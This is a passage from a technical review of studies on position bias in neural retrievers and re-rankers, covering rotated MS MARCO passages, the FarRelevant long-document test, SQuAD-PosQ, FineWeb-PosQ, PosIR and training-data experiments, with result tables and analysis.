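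Rau and Kamps removed all position information from BERT. The resulting model's scores don't depend on word order, so it can't favor the start of a passage. Its nDCG@10 on MS MARCO was 0.663, compared with 0.690 for ordinary BERT, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Robust04, a news collection that neither model was trained on, it scored 0.462, compared with 0.443 for ordinary BERT. A re-ranker for short passages apparently needs very little information about position, so its designers can remove a source of bias with little loss in ranking quality.

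### Moving from MS MARCO to SQuAD

Developers often train a re-ranker first on MS MARCO, because it is large, and then on a smaller dataset of their own. Position bias from the first stage could carry over to the second. Hofstätter and colleagues tested this by training their models on original or rotated MS MARCO passages, then on the original SQuAD. The table gives MRR on the original SQuAD test set.

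| Re-ranker | SQuAD only | Original MS MARCO first | Rotated MS MARCO first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint BERT | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Separate BERT | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| TK | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.832 |

Rotation raised the scores of separate BERT and TK by 0.004 and 0.005, respectively. Both gains were statistically significant, but each was only about half as large as the gain from adding ordinary MS MARCO training. Joint BERT did no better with rotation. The effect was probably small because training on SQuAD's 86,821 questions, whose answers are more evenly spread, had already corrected most of the bias. Testing the models on SQuAD without training them on it would show more clearly how much bias carries over.

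Hofstätter and colleagues recommend rotating MS MARCO passages whenever developers use them for this kind of first-stage training. The case is strongest for models that compute passage vectors in advance, since those were the ones that improved. It is weaker for models that read the query and passage together, especially since *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* found that three newer such re-rankers scored almost equally well wherever the answer was.

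## MS MARCO documents: rankers that read only the first 512 tokens

MS MARCO also has a collection of 3.2 million whole web documents, which average about 1,400 tokens. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and researchers have built many re-rankers to get around this limit. Boytsov and colleagues compared more than 20 of them with the simplest alternative, cutting off each document after 512 tokens. Reading further barely helped on the standard tests, but the same models differed enormously on a new test where the first 512 tokens contained nothing relevant.

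The researchers have revised the study several times since 2022, and the detailed scores in this section come from the 2024 revision. The published version, *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main findings and adds models and datasets.

### Ways to read a long document

BERT compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The models in the study handle this growth in different ways.

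- FirstP keeps the start of the document and ignores the rest. The query and some special markers take up part of the 512 tokens, which leaves about 477 for the document.
- MaxP cuts the document into overlapping chunks, scores each one against the query and uses the highest score. If three chunks score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the document gets 0.9, whereas FirstP would give it 0.2.
- PARADE also reads the chunks separately, but merges their vectors before scoring. PARADE Attention takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on each chunk's vector. PARADE Transformer passes the vectors to a second, smaller network that can compare the chunks with one another.
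- Whole-document models take in the long text in one pass. Longformer and BigBird save work by comparing each token with only some of the others. JINA, MOSAIC and TinyLLaMA compare all of them, using a faster way of doing the calculation.

Most of these models are small by current standards, with 100 to 200 million parameters, while TinyLLaMA has about a billion. The researchers gave the long-document models at most 1,431 tokens, or three chunks of 477, and trained each model three times with different random seeds.

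### Little gain on the standard tests

The study compares each long-document model with its own FirstP version, the same network with truncated input. This matters because newer networks often rank better for reasons unrelated to length. On MS MARCO, Longformer's MRR is 0.018 higher than that of BERT with FirstP, but truncated Longformer is already 0.010 ahead, so only 0.008 of the difference comes from reading more of the document.

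The table gives MRR on 5,193 MS MARCO development queries. The last column gives the average relative gain across those queries, 145 queries from the TREC Deep Learning track (a yearly evaluation with expert judgments), and Robust04, a collection of news and government documents.

| Model | Its FirstP version | Long input | Average gain, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP (BERT) | 0.394 | 0.392 | +1.9% |
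| PARADE Attention (BERT) | 0.394 | 0.416 | +5.0% |
| PARADE Transformer (BERT) | 0.394 | 0.419 | +4.2% |
| Longformer | 0.404 | 0.412 | +3.6% |
| TinyLLaMA | 0.395 | 0.402 | +3.0% |
| MOSAIC | 0.423 | 0.421 | +2.4% |
| JINA | 0.422 | 0.416 | +2.0% |
| BigBird | 0.408 | 0.397 | −7.3% |

No model gained more than 5% on average from reading past the first 512 tokens, and several did worse. PARADE Attention, which gained the most, took 2.5 times as long to run as its FirstP version. A developer could get the same improvement by replacing BERT with ELECTRA, a similar network with better initial training. ELECTRA scored 0.417 on MS MARCO using only the first 512 tokens.

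One possible explanation is that the models can't use long text, in which case researchers need better models. Another is that the tests don't require it because the relevant text is nearly always at the start, in which case even a perfect long-document model would gain little.

Robust04 documents average only about 600 tokens, so truncation often removes little or nothing, and small gains there are weaker evidence for or against either explanation.

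### Finding the relevant passages in the documents

MS MARCO's document labels don't record where the relevant text is, because the organizers transferred each label from a short passage to the passage's source document. To recover the positions, Boytsov and colleagues had to find the passages in the documents. Exact matching often failed because Microsoft had collected the passages and the documents at different times and many pages had changed, so they used approximate matching, which found about 85% of the passages, and checked a sample by hand.

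They compared the results with FiRA, the dataset in which students graded snippets of relevant documents.

| Chunk (477 tokens each) | MS MARCO passages that start here | FiRA relevant text that starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| 2nd | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 3rd | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Later | about 2.5% | about 4% |

Only 71.0% of the MS MARCO passages both start and end in the first chunk. Roughly another 15% start there but run past its end, so FirstP cuts off part of them.

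The unmatched passages could change the 85.9% figure, but not by enough to remove the skew. Matched passages that start in the first chunk make up 73% of all passages (0.85 × 85.9%), so the true share is between 73%, if every unmatched passage starts later, and 88%, if every one starts in the first chunk. Boytsov and colleagues think a large error is unlikely because the changed pages were probably skewed in the same way as their earlier versions. That is reasonable, though long, frequently updated pages could be both harder to match and less skewed.

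FiRA is a better check because it doesn't depend on matching or on the software that extracted MS MARCO's passages. Hofstätter and colleagues also showed the snippets in random order, so the students couldn't favor a document's opening by giving up early. The skew toward the start of whole documents is therefore probably real.

FiRA's counts miss any relevant text outside its snippets, and the researchers kept at most 30 snippets per document, or roughly 4,000 words. The documents average 3,039 words but have a median of 1,171, so a few must be extremely long. The 24,199 snippets, of up to 130 words each, cover at most about half of the total text. Even so, Hofstätter and colleagues stress that a considerable number of relevant snippets came late in the documents.

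They also compared the students' highlights with the text used by TKL, a version of their TK model for long documents. TKL bases its score on three 30-word regions. These regions came disproportionately from the start of documents and missed many relevant passages, yet TKL's ranking scores were among the best at the time.

### How much the skew can explain

The position counts give a rough limit on how much a long-document model could gain. Suppose a model scores s on average when the passage starts anywhere in its input, and 0 otherwise. It would score 0.859s with FirstP and (0.859 + 0.091 + 0.026)s = 0.976s with three chunks, which is about 14% higher.

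PARADE Transformer had the largest gain on the MS MARCO development queries, at 6.3%. The skew therefore makes large gains impossible under these assumptions, but doesn't fully explain why the actual gains were so small.

This is probably partly because FirstP scores well above zero on documents with late passages. The opening of a real document usually shows its topic, and a re-ranker can often recognize the right document from that alone. Documents also tend to have more than one relevant part. FiRA's students found 4,431 relevant snippets in 1,990 documents, or about 2.2 per document, so a ranker that misses a late one may still see another near the start.

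These counts fit the view that the tests don't require long reading, but a model that couldn't use anything after the first chunk would also score about the same as FirstP.

### A collection with nothing relevant at the start

Boytsov and colleagues built MS MARCO FarRelevant to separate the two explanations. They combined MS MARCO's short passages into about 530,000 artificial documents that average 1,100 tokens. Each document contains exactly one relevant passage among randomly selected ones, and the relevant passage never starts before token 512. Each query has one relevant document. The dataset is a variant of the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a system must find one useful passage in a lot of irrelevant text.

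If long-document models can use later text, some should do much better than FirstP on this collection; otherwise, they should all fail as FirstP does.

The researchers tested the models after training them on ordinary MS MARCO documents, and again after fine-tuning them on 50,000 FarRelevant queries. For each of 1,000 test queries, the models reordered 100 candidates picked by a first-stage retriever. The table gives MRR.

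| Ranking method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Retriever's order, unchanged | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| FirstP (BERT) | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP (BERT) | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| PARADE Attention (BERT) | 0.300 | 0.337 |
| PARADE Transformer (BERT) | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC | 0.120 | 0.397 |

MaxP and FirstP use the same BERT network and the same original training documents. On MS MARCO's development queries, their scores differ by 0.002. On FarRelevant, before any fine-tuning, MaxP scores 0.297 and FirstP 0.016. MaxP could already use text after the first chunk, but doing so could barely improve its score on MS MARCO.

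Results are more mixed for models that read whole documents. Before fine-tuning, JINA scored 0.069, TinyLLaMA 0.078, MOSAIC 0.120 and BigBird 0.126, all worse than the retriever's original order. These models could read the relevant passages but mostly failed to use them. MOSAIC overtook MaxP after fine-tuning, so its design can't have caused its low score. Boytsov and colleagues conclude that such models had overfitted to the position skew in their training data.

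The first explanation is therefore partly right for these models, although the cause is their training. They had learned from documents in which later text rarely mattered, and the standard tests didn't reveal the problem because they had the same skew.

MaxP's design protects it from this because BERT reads each chunk separately and numbers its tokens from the beginning each time. The network therefore gets no information about whether a chunk comes from the start or the end of the document. It could still learn to favor the start of a chunk, but not the first chunk over the third. The weighted average in PARADE Attention also ignores the order of the chunks, and its score held up as well as MaxP's.

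### Why FirstP does worse than chance

Before fine-tuning, FirstP scored between 0.015 and 0.021 across the different networks, less than half of the 0.052 for random order, though Boytsov and colleagues describe it as performing roughly at the random level. A model with no information about the right document should match random order, so these models must have been ranking it lower than chance would.

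The likely reason is that the retriever chooses documents that resemble the query somewhere in their text. In many of the wrong documents, that resemblance will be in the first 512 tokens. In the right document, the relevant passage always comes later, and the opening is random. FirstP reads only the first 512 tokens, so it ranks these wrong documents above the right one.

Some arithmetic supports this. If the right document is equally likely to be at any of 100 ranks, the expected MRR is

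(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100 ≈ 0.052

If half of the candidates have misleading openings and FirstP ranks all of them above the right document, the right document falls at random among ranks 51 to 100. The expected MRR is then 0.014, close to the actual scores.

After fine-tuning, FirstP's scores rose to between 0.079 and 0.091, although its input still didn't include the start of the relevant passage. It may have learned to rank documents with matching openings lower. If it ruled out half of the candidates this way and ordered the rest at random, its MRR would be 0.090. The real proportion may not be exactly half, but the same assumption gives about the right score both times.

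FarRelevant also has a position skew, because its relevant passages never start in the first 512 tokens. During fine-tuning, a position-sensitive model can learn to ignore the opening, which would help it on the test set. MaxP can't learn this because it has no information about which chunk comes first. This shortcut could explain some of PARADE Transformer's 28% lead over MaxP after fine-tuning, or some of Longformer's 22% lead.

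This probably doesn't explain the whole lead. AvgP, which simply averages the chunk vectors, also has no information about chunk order, and it beat MaxP by 11% after fine-tuning. Ignoring the opening raised FirstP only to about 0.09, so the fine-tuned models must also find the relevant passage to reach scores near 0.4. The results are strong evidence that these models can learn to use late text, but weaker evidence about which of them does so best.

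### The limits of random passages

Real documents don't jump between unrelated subjects every few sentences, so the whole-document models might have failed before fine-tuning because the text was unfamiliar rather than because the relevant passage came late. The same doubt arose with the rotated passages of Hofstätter and colleagues, who used SQuAD as a comparison. A similar control here would use the same random passages but put the relevant one first. If JINA did well on that control and badly on FarRelevant, position would be the cause.

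MaxP's results make unfamiliar text a less likely explanation. MS MARCO's passages are short enough that several fit into one chunk, so MaxP's input also changed subject abruptly, and it still worked without fine-tuning. But unlike JINA, MaxP never processed the whole text at once.

FarRelevant also exaggerates how badly FirstP would do on real documents with late answers. An article about hypertension may not mention a particular complication until its last section, but its opening is still about hypertension, and FirstP can use that. In FarRelevant, the opening has no connection to the relevant passage.

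Finally, FarRelevant tests only whether a model can find one short passage. A model could do well on it without being able to combine statements from different parts of a document, which some real questions require. Boytsov and colleagues acknowledge that documents made of random passages are an imperfect substitute for real ones. They base their case on FarRelevant together with the strong FirstP scores and the position counts.

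### Differences that a skewed test hides

In the earlier cases, position skew mostly made biased models look better than they were, but here it also made very different models look alike. The overall score weights each position by its share of the test answers, so a large difference between two models at a rare position barely affects the total. Only about 14% of the passages start after the first chunk, so a gap of 0.20 on those queries contributes only 0.028 to the overall gap.

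A small advantage unrelated to handling long text can then reverse the ranking. On MS MARCO's development queries, JINA scores 0.416 with long input and MaxP scores 0.392, so a developer would choose JINA. On FarRelevant, without fine-tuning, MaxP scores more than four times as high as JINA. JINA's lead on MS MARCO seems to come from a better network, since its FirstP version leads BERT's FirstP version by even more.

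Boytsov and colleagues note that changing the random seed in training can move a score by a few percent, about as much as most of the gains from reading more of each document. A researcher who trained each model only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better way of handling long documents.

FirstP is still a reasonable choice for documents like those in MS MARCO, because it runs at least twice as fast as the long-document models and scores only slightly lower on such documents. But it would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that long-document models are all about equally good, or that none of them can do more than FirstP.

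Longer documents don't necessarily solve the problem. Boytsov and colleagues point to the LoCo benchmark, where documents in 11 of the 12 datasets average tens of thousands of tokens. E5, a dense retriever limited to 512 tokens, still reached an nDCG@10 between 0.4 and 0.85 on seven of the 12. A version of E5 that accepts about 4,000 tokens did well on LongEmbed, a benchmark designed to be harder than LoCo, but scored at about chance on FarRelevant.

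The published study found the same skew toward early positions in all four long-document collections it examined, and in six BEIR datasets that researchers usually regard as short. It also tested RankGPT, which prompts a large language model to rank candidate texts. Using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, RankGPT also scored at about the random level on FarRelevant. Boytsov and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the skew causes the low scores, but this is less convincing for RankGPT, which doesn't need training on MS MARCO's labels. They also tried to remove the skew from the training data, with limited success.

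## SQuAD-PosQ, FineWeb-PosQ and PosIR: retrieval tests that control where the answer sits

Rotated passages and documents made of random passages can reveal position bias, but models may also fail on them because the text is unfamiliar. Newer retrieval tests reduce this problem. Some leave every document intact and compare questions whose answers lie in different places. This keeps the text natural, but questions about early and late text may differ in difficulty. Others keep the question the same and move only the sentence that answers it, but that sentence may then not fit the text around it.

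### Grouping questions by where the answer starts

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, presents two tests built from intact passages. SQuAD-PosQ has 92,749 questions from SQuAD 2.0. For each question, a system must find the right passage among 20,233. The researchers sorted the questions into six groups by where the answer starts, from the first 100 characters to beyond the first 500, and scored each group separately.

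SQuAD's passages are short, and many retrievers' training data probably includes them. The second test, FineWeb-PosQ, therefore uses 13,902 educational web texts of 500 to 1,023 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions about 256-word chunks, and a simple rule assigned each chunk to the beginning, middle or end of its text. Three re-rankers then scored each question against each third of its text, and the researchers kept a question only if all three gave the intended third the highest score. After balancing the groups and running further checks with language models, they had 25,775 questions, spread almost evenly over the thirds.

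The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for ten of the systems.

| System | SQuAD-PosQ, first 100 characters | SQuAD-PosQ, after 500 | FineWeb-PosQ, beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 76.62 | 79.49 | 89.40 | 90.80 | 88.36 |
| text-embedding-3-large (dense) | 85.19 | 71.10 | 81.72 | 75.95 | 79.50 |
| voyage-3-large (dense) | 89.93 | 86.73 | 92.76 | 87.46 | 83.38 |
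| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 89.16 | 78.82 | 90.80 | 83.35 | 73.66 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (dense) | 93.04 | 90.72 | 77.24 | 85.12 | 85.98 |
| bge-m3 (dense mode) | 84.47 | 74.61 | 88.77 | 78.39 | 71.88 |
| bge-m3 (ColBERT mode) | 89.88 | 86.36 | 92.77 | 86.38 | 81.82 |
| jina-colbert-v2 (ColBERT-style) | 93.52 | 78.14 | 91.69 | 56.45 | 45.91 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (re-ranker) | 93.53 | 94.52 | 94.25 | 96.10 | 94.87 |
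| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (re-ranker) | 93.38 | 94.31 | 95.61 | 97.02 | 96.74 |

BM25 is a useful control because it ignores word order. Its scores can vary between groups only because the groups contain different questions and passages. On SQuAD-PosQ, it scores about 3 points higher on the latest answers than on the earliest, so the late questions are evidently not harder for every retriever. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores 14 points lower on the latest answers than on the earliest.

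A ColBERT-style model stores a vector for every token of a document, while a dense retriever stores one vector for the whole text. The bge-m3 model can work either way with the same underlying network and training data. On FineWeb-PosQ, its score drops 17 points as a dense retriever and 11 in ColBERT mode when the answer is at the end of the text rather than the beginning. Compressing a whole text into one vector therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. The researchers ran the ColBERT-style models and re-rankers on smaller samples to save computing time, but bge-m3's dense scores were nearly the same on the samples as on the full sets.

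The much larger loss for jina-colbert-v2 might be partly due to a setting that cuts off long inputs, since the model still scores 91.80 on SQuAD-PosQ when the answer starts between characters 400 and 500. The dense and ColBERT-style models drop by an average of 15.6% when the answer comes late. All six re-rankers stay within 3 points of their best score on both tests.

### The Position Sensitivity Index

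To compare models by a single number, Zeng and colleagues introduced the Position Sensitivity Index. If s is the list of a model's scores at the different positions,

PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s)

On SQuAD-PosQ, text-embedding-3-large scores 85.19 at its best answer position and 71.10 at its worst, a drop of about a sixth. Its PSI is therefore 1 − 71.10 / 85.19, or 0.165.

PSI does not measure how good a model is, because a model that scores 10 everywhere has a PSI of 0. On SQuAD-PosQ, Qwen3-Embedding-8B has a PSI of 0.116, about twice BM25's 0.059, but it scores higher than BM25 in five of the six groups. Anyone choosing by PSI alone would pick BM25, the worse retriever, so PSI should be reported with the average score.

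The index also doesn't show the direction of a bias. On FineWeb-PosQ, voyage-3-large and NV-Embed-v2 have almost the same PSI, 0.101 and 0.102, but voyage-3-large does worst when the answer is at the end of the text and NV-Embed-v2 when it is at the beginning.

BM25's PSI of 0.059 on SQuAD-PosQ shows that differences between questions can produce a value that high without any position bias. The researchers call a model notably biased if its PSI is at least 0.03 on both tests, which is a low threshold. On SQuAD-PosQ, voyage-3-large and NV-Embed-v2 meet it with 0.036 and 0.030, both lower than BM25's PSI. These two models' results on FineWeb-PosQ are better evidence of bias, because BM25's PSI is only 0.027 there.

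### Moving one sentence

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) moved the answer to different positions in a text while keeping the question the same. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles with human annotations of individual facts, and turned each fact into a query with a template, such as "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?" They chose queries that a single sentence in the article could answer and removed any other sentence that mentioned the subject or the answer. They then placed the answer sentence first, second, third and so on. Every version contains the same sentences, so neither content nor length can explain a difference in scores.

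All six dense retrievers scored documents higher when the answer sentence came first. The preference was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, and weaker in Dragon+ and RetroMAE.

The researchers measured the preference with a t-statistic, the average score difference divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs of documents, any t above 1.97 is statistically significant, which takes an average difference of only 0.12 standard deviations. A large t therefore shows a consistent preference, but not how far a document would fall in a ranking. The nDCG@10 losses on SQuAD-PosQ and FineWeb-PosQ are a better measure of the practical effect.

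The same method showed that the retrievers also scored an answer sentence higher alone than with the rest of its article after it. They preferred names spelled exactly as in the query, so a query about "Seyhun" matched "Seyhun" better than "Houshang Seyhoun". The t-statistic for this literal matching was 14.37 for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+, which corresponds to an average difference of about one standard deviation. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the biases toward short, early and literally matching text were the strongest, ahead of a bias toward repeated names.

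The researchers then combined the biases. For a question about who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity, one document repeated the game's name twice and added that it had received mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the six dense retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher between 0.4% and 2.4% of the time. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERTv2 and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever trained for questions that require reasoning. Random choice would give 50%. When the researchers also added a false answer to the misleading document, five of the six dense retrievers ranked that document higher every time.

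This test shows how badly retrievers can fail, but not how much of the failure comes from position. The document with the answer is also longer, mentions the game less often and is mostly about something else, so a system that compares topics could reasonably prefer the other document. Moving the Ubisoft sentence to the top of its document would have separated the effect of position from these other differences.

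The researchers also examined 60 ordinary retrieval errors by hand. They linked 33 to long documents and only two to position bias, although an error could have more than one cause. Position may matter more than these counts suggest, because an answer can come very late only in a long document.

### Separating position from length

Suppose a retriever has no position bias but scores 80 on short documents and 50 on long ones. If half of the early answers are in short documents and half in long ones, its score on early answers is 65. If all the late answers are in long documents, its score on those is 50. Its PSI is then 1 − 50/65, or 0.23, entirely because of document length.

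In SQuAD-PosQ, questions with later answers tend to come from longer passages, since an answer that starts after 500 characters must be in a passage longer than that. In FineWeb-PosQ, it is probably the questions about the beginning that come mostly from longer texts. A chunk counts as part of the beginning only if it lies entirely within the first third, and a full 256-word chunk fits there only in texts of more than about 768 words. If long texts are harder to retrieve, this would make primacy bias look smaller than it is.

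PosIR, which Zeng and colleagues released in January 2026, groups queries by document length and compares answer positions within each group. It measures position as a fraction of the document's length, so a short document can have a late answer too. The benchmark has 421,708 queries in 310 datasets, one for each combination of 10 languages and 31 domains. The English and Chinese datasets are originals, but the other 248 are machine translations of the English ones, so their results don't independently confirm the English results or each other.

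DeepSeek-V3.1 read each original document in full and wrote questions about a randomly chosen third of it. It then copied the exact text that answered each question. The researchers dropped questions for which the model found either no clear answer or several possible ones.

They checked each remaining answer by deleting it from a copy of the document. Two re-rankers scored the question against the full document and the shortened copy, and they kept the question only if both re-rankers scored the copy lower. Deleting text can also lower a score by making the document less coherent, so a language model repeated the comparison with a five-point relevance scale. One human annotator then reviewed 500 English examples and found that 490 of the marked answers were complete and contained nothing unnecessary.

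### Position bias in longer documents

The researchers tested ten dense retrievers on documents of up to 2,048 tokens, divided into four length groups. They computed PSI from 20 positions in each group. The table compares results for the shortest and longest groups, averaged over languages, for eight of the models.

| Retriever | nDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | PSI | nDCG@10, 1,537–2,048 tokens | PSI |
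|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 61.28 | 0.21 | 32.01 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.93 | 0.21 | 43.32 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 71.63 | 0.13 | 50.96 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.68 | 0.12 | 53.87 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 75.76 | 0.14 | 52.28 | 0.22 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 74.71 | 0.14 | 54.68 | 0.18 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 74.01 | 0.11 | 27.65 | 0.32 |
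| NV-Embed-v2 | 70.48 | 0.19 | 16.27 | 0.81 |

The ten models' average PSI rises from 0.18 in the shortest group to 0.32, 0.39 and 0.41 in the longer ones. Most of the models do worse as the answer moves toward the end.

The PSI values for short documents are close to what chance would produce. PosIR has about 42,000 English queries, or roughly 500 for each combination of length and position. At that sample size, chance differences between the best and worst of 20 positions would give an unbiased model a PSI of very roughly 0.05 to 0.1. The rise in PSI for longer documents is much too large to be chance.

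Holding length fixed also shows that long documents can be hard at every position. The score of inf-retriever-v1 falls by 20 points from the shortest group to the longest, but its PSI rises only from 0.14 to 0.18, so most of the loss comes from something other than position. Its PSI also drops from 0.21 in the second group to 0.17 in the third. Zeng and colleagues attribute such drops to models doing uniformly badly on long documents, but this doesn't fit inf-retriever-v1, which has the highest score of the ten models in the third group.

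The researchers found no clear connection between PSI and model size or design. Within the Qwen3 family, however, larger models are less sensitive to position in the longest documents. The same is true on FineWeb-PosQ, where PSI falls from 0.259 to 0.212 to 0.189 as model size increases. This is only one family, and even its largest model is still clearly biased.

### What a leaderboard predicts about long documents

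Zeng and colleagues also compared how PosIR and the MMTEB retrieval leaderboard rank models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 for documents of up to 512 tokens but only 0.39 for the longest documents, where it was not statistically significant. They suggest that MMTEB mainly reflects performance on short documents.

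The decline in correlation depends on one of the ten models, KaLM-Embedding-12B, which ranks first on MMTEB but ninth on the longest documents. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.75 for the shortest group and 0.78 for the longest. MMTEB rankings therefore matched the order of the other nine models about equally well at both lengths.

KaLM-Embedding-12B fails mostly because of document length. Its developers trained it mainly on short inputs, and its PSI of 0.32 in the longest group is below average. The low correlation is therefore a reason to test models on long documents, but it is not evidence that MMTEB rewards position bias.

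### A retriever that favors the end

NV-Embed-v2 is the clearest exception to primacy bias. On FineWeb-PosQ, it scores 77.24 when the answer is at the beginning and 85.98 when it is at the end. It also does better on PosIR when the answer is near the end of the document.

NV-Embed-v2's PSI of 0.81 for the longest documents exaggerates the bias, however. The model was trained mostly on English and almost completely fails on the longest Arabic documents, with an nDCG@10 of 0.21 out of 100. When scores are that close to zero, one position with no successes is enough to push PSI to 1. In English, where the model scores 47.37 on the longest documents, its PSI is 0.57, which is still very high.

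Zeng and colleagues looked for signs of this preference inside the models by measuring how strongly each token affected the match between query and document. They used 3,131 pairs in which the answer was near the middle of a long document. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the influence peaked sharply at the very beginning of the document. In NV-Embed-v2, it was low for the first fifth and rose from the middle to the end. These patterns match the two models' biases, though the researchers stress that this doesn't prove a cause.

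The 2025 work also compares the vector for a whole text with separate vectors for its beginning, middle and end. For NV-Embed-v2, the vector for the beginning was the most similar to the whole-text vector on both text collections, although the model retrieves FineWeb-PosQ texts worst when the answer is at the beginning. An opening usually introduces the topic of the whole text, so high similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglects the rest.

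### Why re-rankers look robust in 2025

The new results for re-rankers seem to conflict with the 2021 results of Hofstätter and colleagues, whose joint BERT re-ranker lost about a tenth of its MRR on rotated MS MARCO passages. Zeng and colleagues credit the robustness of the newer models to reading the query and passage together, but that can't be the whole explanation, because joint BERT reads them together too.

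Training data is a more likely explanation, since the same network lost less than 1% on rotated passages when both its training and test data came from SQuAD. The newer re-rankers have up to eight billion parameters and probably learned from a wider mix of texts. Boytsov and colleagues' results for long-document re-rankers also support this explanation, since MOSAIC did badly on late passages until they trained it on some.

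The tests also differ in that rotation keeps the same question and moves its answer, while SQuAD-PosQ and FineWeb-PosQ compare different questions. The newer tests are easier too. They have at most 20,233 passages, compared with 8.8 million in MS MARCO, and most of the re-rankers' scores are above 90, which leaves little room for position bias to show. FineWeb-PosQ also leaves out questions that the three re-rankers used to filter it couldn't match to the right third of the passage. Those re-rankers saw each third separately, so the filtering doesn't directly favor any position, but it probably removes questions that re-rankers find hard.

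Running the newer re-rankers on rotated MS MARCO passages, and the old joint BERT on SQuAD-PosQ, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests. Neither study did this. Re-rankers also need testing on documents longer than those in FineWeb-PosQ. PosIR has these, but Zeng and colleagues tested only dense retrievers on it, and its deletion check would make it a lenient test for re-rankers. If a re-ranker ignores the end of a document, deleting an answer there won't lower its score, and the check removes the questions where the score doesn't drop.

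A re-ranker that is robust to where the answer sits inside a passage may still be sensitive to the order of the passages. Some re-rankers are large language models that process a whole list of candidate passages at once. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) moved the relevant MS MARCO passage through all 20 places in such a list, and the existing re-rankers it tested did worse when the passage came late.

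A re-ranker can correct a dense retriever's position bias only for documents that the retriever includes among its candidates. If the re-ranker receives the top 100 candidates, but the retriever ranks the right document 150th because its answer comes late in the text, the re-ranker cannot recover that document.

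## Eight retrievers trained on answers in chosen positions

Removing position bias from a dense retriever is better than relying on a re-ranker to correct it, but that requires knowing where the bias comes from. Coelho and colleagues looked for the training stage where it appears. Two years later, Yu and colleagues changed where the evidence sits in the training data and measured the effect.

### Following one retriever through its training

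Coelho and colleagues trained a version of T5 with 220 million parameters that accepts 2,048 tokens. The training had three stages.

- In language-model training, the model fills in short missing pieces of web documents.
- In contrastive pre-training, the researchers cut two random pieces out of each document. The model learns to give pieces of the same document similar vectors and pieces of different documents dissimilar ones.
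- In fine-tuning, the model does the same with MS MARCO queries and their relevant documents.

After language-model training, the model filled gaps about equally well in every tenth of a document, and its vector for the whole document was about equally similar to its vectors for the ten parts. After contrastive pre-training, the similarity fell from the first part to the last. To test the fine-tuned model, the researchers moved the relevant passage to ten different positions in the relevant documents for 1,130 queries. The model did better when the passage came first, and worse when it came anywhere else, than it did with the unchanged documents. More fine-tuning made the bias stronger.

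MS MARCO's position skew could easily explain the last step. The bias after contrastive pre-training is harder to explain, because the random pieces came from all parts of the documents. Coelho and colleagues suspect the inverted pyramid, since the opening of a web page often represents the whole page better than later parts. Another possible cause is that the model had little practice at this stage in using tokens far from the start, because no piece was longer than half of its document.

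Observation alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because each stage changed both the task and the training texts. Comparing finished retrievers has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between design and position sensitivity in ten retrievers and suggested that training data might matter more, but the ten models differed in both design and training data.

### Building training sets that differ only in position

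Yu and colleagues divided each of a set of English Wikipedia articles, 256 to 8,192 characters long, into three equal parts. For each part, they gave GPT-4o-mini the whole article and instructed it to write one question answerable only from that part. The three questions for an article had the same imagined reader, difficulty and length, so that these would not vary with position.

Three re-rankers then checked every question by scoring it against each part separately. The researchers kept a question only if

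min over re-rankers [score of the intended part − highest score of the other two] ≥ 0.3

Suppose two re-rankers score the intended part 0.9 and the next best part 0.4, but the third scores them 0.7 and 0.5. The smallest margin is 0.2, so the question fails. Only 16% of the 2.9 million generated questions passed.

From these, the researchers drew four training sets with the same mix of article lengths. One has questions only about the beginnings of articles, one only about the middles and one only about the ends, with 40,945 examples each. The fourth, balanced set has 40,935 examples, split evenly among the three positions.

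They trained eight models on each set, which made 32 retrievers. The models have between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and none had been trained for retrieval before. Four are encoders such as BERT, in which every token can use the whole text, and four are decoders such as GPT-2, in which a token can use only the text before it. One of the models, TinyLlama-NoPE, has no explicit position encoding.

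### Why contrastive training rewards a preference for position

Each training step compares a query q with its own document d⁺ and with the documents of the other queries in the batch. The loss is

L = −log [exp(s(q, d⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ) / τ)]

where s is cosine similarity, the sum covers d⁺ and the other documents, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls whenever the right document becomes more similar to the query relative to the wrong ones. It makes no difference how the model achieves this, so training rewards any feature that helps to separate right from wrong documents.

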